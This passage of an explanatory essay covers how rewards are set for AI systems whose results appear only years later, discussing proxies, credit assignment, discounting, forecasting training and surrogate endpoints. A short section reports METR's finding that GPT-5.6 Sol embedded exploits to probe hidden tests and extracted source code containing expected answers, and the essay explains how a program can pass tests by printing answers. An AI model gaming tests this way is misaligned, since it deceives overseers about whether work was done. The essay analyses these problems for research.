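# Who sets the reward when an AI system's results can only be judged years later

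## Rewards, proxies and outcomes that arrive late

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure gives the action a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers use the method to turn a language model, which at first can only continue a text, into an assistant or agent that answers questions, writes software and works through long tasks. The method only works if somebody can supply the score. Scoring a sum or a short computer program takes seconds, but the results people care about from a line of research, a child's schooling or a new railway may take ten years to appear. Anyone who wants to train a system on such work has to choose a score long before then.

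### How a reward changes a model

A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do. For a language model the policy is the trained model itself: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The reward is the number that the training process gives to the system's behaviour. The word comes from the study of animal learning, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, recount. When a task has several steps, each step can earn its own reward, and the sum over time is the return:

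G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

(Many algorithms also discount, which means that they multiply later rewards by a factor below one.)

Suppose a model attempts the same maths problem eight times and gets it right three times. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.375. One common kind of algorithm subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, which leaves +0.625 for the correct attempts and −0.375 for the wrong ones. It then changes the model's weights slightly, so that the steps in the correct attempts become more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less so. Because the update uses only the reward, and not the reason an attempt earned it, the model drifts over many thousands of problems towards whatever habits went along with high rewards.

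For current language models the score comes mostly from human comparisons or from automatic checks. Training on human comparisons goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and has two steps. First, many raters look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. In the usual version the reward model gives every text a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers text A to text B is

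P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of two points means a preference about 88% of the time. Then developers train the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly. Lambert and colleagues point out that the mathematics came from control problems, such as running a machine on as little energy as possible, where a best solution exists and engineers can recognise it. A model of many people's preferences offers no such best solution, and the preferences themselves drift.

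Rewards that come from automatic checks are called verifiable rewards. The reward for mathematics can come from a known answer, and the reward for code from a unit test, a small program that runs another program and compares its output with the expected one. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model went through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and that the advance was greatest where answers are easy to verify. In 2026, reinforcement learning remained harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

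The speed of scoring matters because training runs in a loop. The algorithm scores a batch of attempts and updates the policy, which then produces the next batch, so each update has to wait for its scores. A thousand updates take about six weeks if each waits an hour, and a thousand years if each waits a year. RLHF avoids part of this delay because the raters do much of their work beforehand, and the reward model then scores each text in a fraction of a second. But the raters also decide within minutes, or hours at most, and have only the two texts to judge from.

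### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that training rewards in place of what people want. Passing unit tests is a proxy for working software, and a rater's preference is one for good advice. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people make it a target.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write a program that sorts customer records, and the reward is the share of ten tests the program passes. When human programmers write such a program, one that passes all ten tests usually sorts correctly. But a program that just prints the ten expected answers also gets full marks, without sorting anything. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so it can produce programs like this, and once it does, a high score is no longer evidence that the program sorts correctly.

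METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Because METR tested a finished model, its finding is evidence of this behaviour but not of which training rewards produced it.

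*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites two results that make the worry about proxy rewards more precise. Skalse and colleagues showed formally in 2022 that increasing a proxy reward can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Gao and colleagues then found in experiments that stronger optimisation against a proxy at first improved performance on a "gold-standard" measure and later reduced it. A proxy can therefore look sound under light optimisation. Gao and colleagues could see the turning point because they had the gold-standard measure. With a late outcome, which people can observe only months or years after the action, nobody has that measure during training.

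### Three cases

Three imaginary systems show how much of the outcome is still missing at each date. One proposes research projects, one tutors schoolchildren, and one advises a government on public spending. Each entry is something an evaluator could plausibly measure at that date.

| System | After a day | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposer | Reviewers' ratings of the proposal; whether the method and budget hold together | Whether the first experiments worked; a paper; perhaps an attempt at replication | Whether other researchers built on the result; a treatment, a technique or a dead end |
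| Tutor | Quiz score; time spent practising; whether the pupil enjoyed the lesson | Exam results; how much the pupil still remembers; whether the pupil keeps up the subject | Education completed; work; whether the former pupil can learn something new without help |
| Spending adviser | Whether the sums add up; ratings from officials or citizens | Money spent; clinics opened; waiting times | Health, earnings and upkeep costs, set against similar places that spent differently |

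The columns differ in what they measure as well as when. On the first day, an evaluator mostly learns about the proposal, lesson or advice itself and how people react to it. After ten years, the evaluator learns about the world, but many other things have also acted on it by then, so it is hard to work out how much the original action contributed (the problem of credit assignment). This makes the one-year column tempting. Its entries are candidate surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a late outcome. Whether they are suitable depends on how well they predict the last column.

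Waiting doesn't remove every difficulty either. The research proposer's rejected projects have no ten-year record. The pupil's idea of a good life may have changed, partly because of the tutor. And a spending plan can make one district healthier and another poorer, so residents would still disagree about whether it went well even with complete data. To train on that outcome, somebody would have to combine both effects into one number.

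### What is good, what will happen, and who decides

Anyone who sets a reward for work that can only be judged years later answers three questions, often without noticing that there are three: what would count as good, what will happen, and who is entitled to decide.

Großmann similarly distinguishes a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic one (what people want, and what consequences actions will have) and a dynamic one (the target moves over time, partly because AI systems change what people value). The first two match the first two questions here. The right to decide is not on his list, but it comes up when he considers a proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than searching for one correct set of values, but points out that somebody must then define the fair process.

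What counts as a good result, which project will produce it and who should decide are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. Consider a medical charity that has an AI system choose between a cheaper test for tuberculosis and a basic study of how a certain protein folds. The board might agree that "good" means healthy years of life gained, anywhere in the world, within twenty years, and still not know which project will gain more. If the board instead had perfect foresight but no agreement on values, it might know that the test will gain 40,000 healthy years, mostly in poor countries and soon, and the protein study 50,000, mostly among older patients in rich countries and late. Members who accept every figure could still vote differently. Even with both the agreement and the forecast, the board might not be the right body to choose, since donors, patients or the company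 that trained the system might claim a say. Nor would a legal mandate to decide guarantee that the board had sound values or a good forecast.

Ordinary training reduces all of this to a single score. A rater who gives the tuberculosis project 7 out of 10 has judged what is worth having and guessed what the project will lead to. The rater's authority to do both comes from whoever hired them. If the project disappoints, nobody can tell from the 7 which part went wrong. More data on results could improve the guess, but it would do little to settle a disagreement over values and nothing to answer a complaint that the wrong people were asked. The reward setter, the person or body whose decision fixes the reward, is responsible for the values, the guess and the choice of rater.

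The date of the judgement matters too. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The invention would have looked entirely reasonable given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging only by consequences would condemn the system, and would still have to decide how many years of consequences to count. He prefers to judge an action by what was knowable when it was taken, as courts do in negligence cases. That seems right as a test of whether a system behaved properly. It is less useful to someone who wants a system that picks better projects, because the eventual outcomes are the only direct check on its forecasts.

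### How long current tasks are

AI agents now handle far longer tasks than they did two years ago, but this may not close the gap, because the best-known measure of task length reflects difficulty rather than how long the agent works. That measure is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

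*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating, and METR trusted none of these values.

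On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand and best treated as tentative.

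Work inside companies gives lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, estimates that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. That would put the task length at which agents succeed half the time closer to three hours than to forty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam estimates that the task length for 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. He estimates that extrapolations from benchmarks overshoot these figures by factors of 41 and 33. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met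 its standard for employees.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. The long horizons therefore come from work that can be judged as soon as the agent stops.

Suppose the highest figure is correct. Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, which is 500 times a 40-hour working week, or about nine doublings. At one doubling every four months, agents would be able to complete ten-year tasks after about three years, near the end of 2029. No one has measured anything close to that, and even then the late outcomes would not arrive sooner, because a time horizon measures the hours of work in a task, not the calendar time before its results can be judged. Writing a research proposal or planning a term of lessons takes days, but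 people can judge the result only years later. Faster agents could shorten the delay somewhat for research, since part of it is analysis and programming that they could do themselves. They would barely shorten it for tutoring, because people have to wait for the child to grow up, and a child who was seven in 2026 will be only ten in 2029.

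## What happens if training waits for the real outcome

The most direct way to train on a late outcome is to let the system act, wait for the result, and reward whatever worked. Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, considers this approach for training a model to maximise a company's profit over the coming year. He thinks it a poor strategy because "there isn't enough time" to repeat the process often enough. (He also suspects that training over longer periods makes a model somewhat more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond training.) Even a very patient developer would learn much less from a ten-year outcome than from a unit test.

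### One number for thousands of decisions

Suppose the research proposer from the earlier table also runs the projects it proposes. Over a ten-year project, it makes thousands of decisions about which papers to read, which experiments to run and when to drop an idea. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if the project led to a treatment and 0 if it didn't, and the training algorithm has to determine which decisions contributed to the result.

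Common algorithms make little attempt at this. In the earlier maths example, every step of a correct attempt received the same +0.625, including any steps that were useless or wrong. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts. The approximation gets worse as attempts get longer. In one setup for software tasks that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If such an agent makes a fatal mistake in turn 3, the dozens of sensible steps that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake.

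Averaging over many attempts helps, because good steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But the more decisions a single reward covers, the more attempts are needed. If a final score is the sum of 1,000 independent decisions that matter equally, each accounts for a thousandth of the variation in the score, and the other 999 add noise to any estimate of its effect. Outside events, such as a recession or a rival's discovery, add more noise.

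Zhang proves that a log of actions and outcomes can leave open whether an action helped or harmed, no matter how much data is averaged. For example, suppose a tutor gives hard exercises to rested pupils and easy ones to tired pupils. Half the pupils are tired, the log doesn't record tiredness, and everyone passes. Hard exercises might have worked for everyone, while rested pupils would have failed with easy ones. Or easy exercises might have worked for everyone, while tired pupils would have failed with hard ones. Hard exercises are better overall in the first case and worse in the second, but the log is the same in both.

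The most direct way to measure an action's effect is to return to the same situation, take the other action and compare the results. A developer can do that in a software sandbox by restoring a saved state, but a school can't return a pupil to the age of seven to try the alternative.

### Discounting

When an algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

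G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end, and it reduces the noise from the distant future. It can also make a late outcome count for almost nothing. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a reward five years (1,825 days) away has a weight of 0.99 to the power 1,825, or about 1 in 100 million. A weight of one half would require a daily factor of about 0.9996.

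| Daily discount factor | Weight after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.000001% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 69% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.9996 | 86% | 48% | 23% |

The weight given to a delayed reward also depends on how much time each step covers. If the algorithm multiplies that weight by 0.99 at each step and the agent takes 100 steps a day, a reward about 18 days away counts for one hundred-millionth as much as an immediate one.

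For tasks with a fixed end, a developer can instead set the discount factor γ to 1, so that a late reward keeps its full weight. But the noise from the intervening years then counts in full too. Any choice of γ is a value judgement about how much a result in 2036 is worth compared with one tomorrow, even when an engineer makes it only to keep training stable.

### How many projects it takes

Suppose a funder wants to know whether a new version of the proposer picks better projects than the old one. With the old version 10% of projects succeed, and the new one would raise this to 12%. The funder accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one (the power). The standard approximation for the number of projects in each group is

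n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, this comes to about 3,800 projects in each group. A funder that started 200 projects a year would need 38 years to start them all, then ten more years to get the last results.

The number of projects needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, the funder would need only about 200 projects in each group, so waiting could still reveal a large improvement. Training also doesn't need a statistically significant result before every update, because the errors in many noisy updates partly cancel out. But they cancel only if there are enough outcomes, and a few hundred finished projects with a 10% success rate include only a few dozen successes.

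### By then, the model and the world have changed

AI developers replace their models much faster than long-term outcomes arrive. In 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's new flagship, and Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if each leading model lasted a whole year, the model that chose a project would be about ten generations old when the project's outcome arrived ten years later.

The developer could still use the outcome to train the current model, but the outcome is evidence about the old model's choices. If the new model makes similar choices, an algorithm can reweight the old results by how much more or less likely each choice has become. This doesn't work for projects that the old model never considered, because they have no results to reweight. Training on forecasts has a related problem. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025)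 finds that any fixed set of questions becomes less useful as developers adopt newer models whose training data already covers the answers.

The world also changes while training waits for the outcome. An AI tutor that taught bookkeeping in 2026 might earn a high reward in 2036 because its pupils found good jobs, just as software was taking over those jobs. The reward would then train the next tutor to teach lessons that were no longer useful.

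### Value functions and temporal differences

Researchers have worked on delayed rewards for decades, and their oldest remedy is to predict the outcome along the way. A value function V estimates the expected return from a given situation. Temporal-difference learning compares successive estimates and treats the change as a learning signal:

δ = r_{t+1} + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Say the value function gives a new project a 10% chance of success, and a good pilot study raises this to 30%. Without discounting, the pilot produces a signal of +0.20 straight away, years before anyone has a treatment. The algorithm uses the same signal to correct its estimate for the situation before the pilot.

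This works if the estimates are right, but the system has to learn them. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps of delay. The alternative, averaging complete returns (Monte Carlo estimation), has the noise problem already described. Temporal-difference learning also assumes that the description of the situation contains everything relevant to the future. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that when it doesn't, the estimates may be permanently biased. A record of a pupil's quiz scores, for instance, leaves out most of what will matter in ten years.

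### Reward redistribution and hindsight

RUDDER, a method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the late reward back to the steps that led to it. They train a neural network on completed attempts to predict the final return at every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the predictions for a project are 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30, the steps receive 0.10, 0, +0.25 and −0.05. If the project then succeeds with a reward of 1, a final correction of +0.70 brings the total to 1. Because the redistributed rewards add up to the original return, the best policy stays the same.

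On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method the researchers compared it with. In one task, an agent received a small penalty for each step towards a bomb and a large reward at the end for defusing it. On 52 Atari video games, RUDDER learned faster on 32 and the standard method on 20. RUDDER did considerably better on games with long delays, such as Bowling, but even there an episode of about 200 frames lasts only seconds. The researchers warn that their network has trouble with very long sequences and that redistributing rewards can introduce spurious ones.

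A more basic difficulty with ten-year outcomes is that the network learns from completed attempts, so it has nothing to learn from until a good number of projects have run their ten years. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews later methods that simplify the division of the return, for example by giving every step an equal share, but they also need the return before they can divide it.

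Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and ask how relevant each earlier action was. They object that older methods use time as a stand-in for relevance and give recent actions more credit, which would be a bad rule for research, where the choice of problem comes first. Their hindsight credit assignment weights a reward by a ratio:

probability of the action, given the later outcome / probability of the action under the policy

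Suppose that in a given situation the proposer orders a pilot study 20% of the time, but ordered one in 40% of the cases that later produced a treatment. The ratio is 2, so the pilot counts double. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the chance of reaching that outcome, and the method ignores the reward when judging that action. The algorithm needs many outcomes to estimate the ratio well, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning it efficiently from limited data as an open question.

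Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, work around the shortage of data by using the language model itself to evaluate its actions. They add the successful outcome to the model's prompt, measure the probability it then assigns to each of its earlier actions, and give more credit to the actions that score above average. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a web-navigation benchmark, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, which tests planning. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach that combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step. It did well on the same two benchmarks.

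These gains are real, but they come from tasks where the simulator reports success as soon as the agent finishes. Tan and colleagues' method also assumes that the model can identify which actions lead to success. That is plausible for simple planning tasks, but a model that could identify them in a decade of medical research would already have much of the judgement that the training was meant to teach.

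All of these methods also start from a reward that somebody has defined. Temporal-difference learning predicts it, RUDDER divides it up, and hindsight credit assignment reweights it. If one education ministry rewards a tutor for its pupils' earnings at 30 and another for their satisfaction with life, RUDDER will trace each reward back to particular lessons, quite possibly different ones, but it doesn't determine which of the two outcomes should be rewarded.

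### Training on outcomes people already know

A developer who can't wait ten years for an outcome can train on decisions whose outcomes are already known. Most recent work of this kind concerns forecasting. The developer takes a question that events have since settled, shows the model only information from before a cutoff date, and asks for a probability. The actual outcome determines the reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe this as free supervision because the passage of time supplies the answers, so nobody has to label them.

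A common reward is one minus the Brier score:

r = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% gets a reward of 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A model that estimates the chance at 70% maximizes its expected reward by answering 70%, so the reward encourages it to report its actual estimate.

Training on real outcomes improves forecasts. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), two 14-billion-parameter models wrote pairs of forecasts, and the researchers trained each model to prefer the forecast that had come closer to the truth. Accuracy rose by 7–10% over the original models and by a similar amount over copies trained on randomised outcomes, which suggests that the models learned from what had happened and not just from extra practice. Turtel and colleagues improved a 32-billion-parameter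 model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events occurred.

Chandak and colleagues consider waiting for events too slow for training, so they had a language model write questions from old news. It turned about 248,000 articles into 745,000 candidate questions, of which some 52,000 remained after filtering. The choice of reward greatly affected how the trained model answered. With a Brier-type reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because a correct but hesitant guess earned so little reward. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced that share to about 4%.

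In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to look for its own evidence. They used 2,113 settled questions from Polymarket, a market where traders bet on real events, and set an information cutoff 7 to 90 days before each answer was known. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, while three layers of filters removed material published after the cutoff. Training cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers describe it as ahead of every frontier model they tested.

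These results show better calibration much more clearly than they show an ability to predict outcomes. A lead of 0.002 on 265 questions is close to a tie, and a forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both models. The market price scored 0.189, in a separate comparison where the models could see it. The questions were hard, though, because Afifi and colleagues kept only those on which traders were still undecided at the cutoff.

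### Leaked answers and missing cases

The answers to old questions are already available, and they can leak into training. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected directly contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this, and a model trained without any clean-up got worse at forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes subtler cases. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, presumably because the search engine's ranking reflected information from after the pandemic began. Sometimes the answer can be inferred from the fact that it is already known. If a tester in 2025 already knows whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

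The model's own memory is harder to clean. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that cleaning the dataset isn't enough if the model's weights already contain the answers. To avoid this problem, Chandak and colleagues tested their model only on events after its release. That is practical for questions that are settled within months. But a ten-year outcome known in 2026 comes from a decision made in 2016 or earlier, and a current model has read a great deal about what followed. A developer could train a new model only on text from before 2016, but that model would lack everything written since.

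So a model learns least about long-range forecasts from this method. Paleka and colleagues say that sorting the questions by date doesn't fix this, because a model that has just trained on one month's events only practises predicting the near future. Chandak and colleagues found that, for predictions running to 2028, their model's probabilities contradicted one another less often after training, but they couldn't yet check whether the predictions were right. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on a live stream of questions instead. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, but the developer has to wait for them again.

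Old records also overrepresent whatever survived. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. Reporters write less about it afterwards, so a dataset made from the news probably won't include a question about its revenue later that year, even though the question would have been sensible in 2024. Abandoned research projects that nobody wrote up are missing in the same way. A model trained on what remains will tend to overrate the chances of new companies and new projects.

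The event in a forecasting question usually turns out the same way whatever the model predicts, but a decision can determine which outcomes are ever recorded. If a funder received 1,000 applications in 2010 and supported 100, its records might show that 30 of those succeeded, but they contain no outcomes for the 900 projects it didn't fund. Citation records have the same gap because they can't include papers that were never written. A model trained on the 100 funded projects learns which ones did well among those the reviewers already liked. If the reviewers wrongly turned down every project of a certain kind, the records contain no outcomes that would reveal the mistake. The funder could fill part of the gap by supporting a random sample of the applications it would normally reject, but it would then have to wait ten years to see how they turned out.

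## Early measurements used in place of late outcomes

An evaluator who can't wait ten years for a result can measure something after one year and use old records to estimate the ten-year result from it. A tutoring company might know from former pupils how exam results at 16 relate to earnings at 30. If a new AI tutor raises exam results, the company can calculate how much earnings should rise and reward the tutor straight away. Doctors have relied on such early measurements, called surrogates, for decades, and large online platforms use them to judge thousands of product changes a year, so there is a fair amount of evidence on when they work.

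### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine an experiment with a set of old records. The experiment is too recent to have late outcomes. It records who received the treatment (here, the new tutor), everyone's early measurements, and background facts from before the treatment began. The old records contain the same early measurements and background facts together with the late outcome, but not who received the treatment. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the old records lead one to expect for a person with given early measurements and background:

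μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the late outcome, S the early measurements and X the background facts. The evaluator calculates the index for everyone in the experiment, then estimates the effect on the late outcome as the average for treated people minus the average for untreated people.

If the relation is linear, the estimate takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose that in the old records each extra point in maths goes with $200 more in yearly earnings at age 30, and each extra point in reading with $100 more. A tutor that raises maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2 then has an estimated effect of 5 × 200 + 2 × 100 = $1,200 a year. The company has this estimate when the pupils are 16.

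Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measurements, because a treatment can affect the late outcome by several routes. They give the example of an advertiser who judges adverts by clicks. People who click on an informative advert are more likely to buy, but a clickbait advert also draws clicks from people who don't want the product. An index based on clicks alone therefore predicts sales that don't happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website removes part of the error. Similarly, using several different tests makes it harder for a school to raise the index by teaching to one of them.

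### Three assumptions

The estimate equals the true effect if three assumptions hold. In the table, W is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's late outcomes with and without the treatment (likewise for S), D is the dataset a person belongs to, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X, in the experiment |
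| Surrogacy | Treated and untreated people with the same early measurements and background have the same late outcomes on average | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment |
| Comparability | The same early measurements and background go with the same late outcomes in the old records and in the experiment | D ⊥ Y, given S and X |

Surrogacy amounts to saying that the whole effect of the treatment passes through the early measurements. (Strictly, the symbols require the full distributions of late outcomes to match, and not just the averages.)

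Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. The other two assumptions are harder to establish. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications in the data the method uses, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Checking those two requires an experiment that has already run long enough to measure the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested an index of early measurements using data from GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had followed its randomly assigned participants for nine years. In Riverside county, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues set aside the late outcomes from Riverside and built the index from three other Californian locations. Using six quarters of data on employment,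 earnings and welfare payments, the index estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect of the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the real effect faded. The index was much less accurate with only one quarter of data, when it gave 1.1 points.

This is a good result, but the test was easier than it looks because the late outcome, a nine-year average, included the same six quarters used to predict it. With the full data, Athey and colleagues also tested the assumptions directly. Surrogacy passed at six quarters, but comparability failed because people in Riverside had employment about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. A gap that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other, which may be why the estimate was still close. Without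 the surrogacy assumption, the same data would have been consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so most of the precision comes from that assumption rather than from the measurements.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can also get the direction of an effect wrong. With a single surrogate and linear relations, the estimate and the truth are

estimated effect = b × Δ

true effect = b′ × Δ + d

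where Δ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, b is the slope that the old records show between surrogate and late outcome, b′ is how much the late outcome really changes when the treatment moves the surrogate, and d is any effect that bypasses the surrogate.

Suppose a subscription website changes its home page and visits rise by 4%. In past data, each extra 1% in visits went with 0.5% more retention (the share of subscribers who stay), so the team expects retention to rise by 2%. But the new page also uses misleading headlines, which make readers trust the site less. This lowers retention by 3% without reducing visits during the test. Retention falls by 1% overall, since 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate (here, visits) that is associated with a better outcome, but makes the outcome itself worse.

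The team can't find the missing 3% by applying a better method to the same data. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method that corrects for hidden common causes of the early and late measurements, but even this method has to assume that d is zero. If no dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome, no analysis can detect an effect that bypasses the surrogates.

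The paradox can arise even when the surrogate carries the whole effect. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription, so the slope b in past data overstates how much an extra hour of viewing improves retention. The estimate can also have the wrong sign if a change to the service affects two groups of users differently. Suppose 800 loyal users, who would have stayed anyway, watch an hour more each week, while 200 wavering users watch half an hour less and 20 of them cancel because of the change. Average viewing rises by 0.7 hours a week, but the service loses 20 subscribers.

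A surrogate index can also mislead when a treatment continues for years. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that the index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the evaluator measures the surrogates. That is the right estimate for a six-week training course. But if a child uses an AI tutor for ten years, a surrogate measured after the first year misses the effects of the other nine. Tran and colleagues instead use the short experiment to estimate how people's situations change from one period to the next, and project those changes forward with a value function like the ones used for delayed rewards. Their method needs no old records, but like temporal-difference learning, it needs a complete description of each person's situation. It also assumes that changes keep following the same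 pattern, which is a strong assumption over ten years of childhood.

### A heart drug that improved the surrogate

The best-known medical case concerns extra heartbeats. In people who have had a heart attack, frequent extra beats are a warning sign of sudden death. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, without verified evidence that this reduced the risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) reports that the trial randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so by this early measurement the drugs worked in every participant.

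Journal Watch reports that in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, reports a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from abnormal heart rhythms (confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9). Investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, but stopped that study early as well. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* attributes this to excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and to the small chance of showing a benefit.

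Adding more surrogates might not have corrected the estimate. The summary of the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or several other nonlethal events, and its investigators could not explain why the drugs killed people. An index of all these measurements would probably have missed the harm too. Adding measurements helps only if one of them captures part of the process by which the treatment causes harm, and in this case nobody knew what that process was.

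Doctors have also erred in the other direction because of the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that they extended its result from high-risk patients after a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. Negative results also carry over only between comparable groups, so a surrogate that failed in one group may still work in another.

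### What online platforms have found

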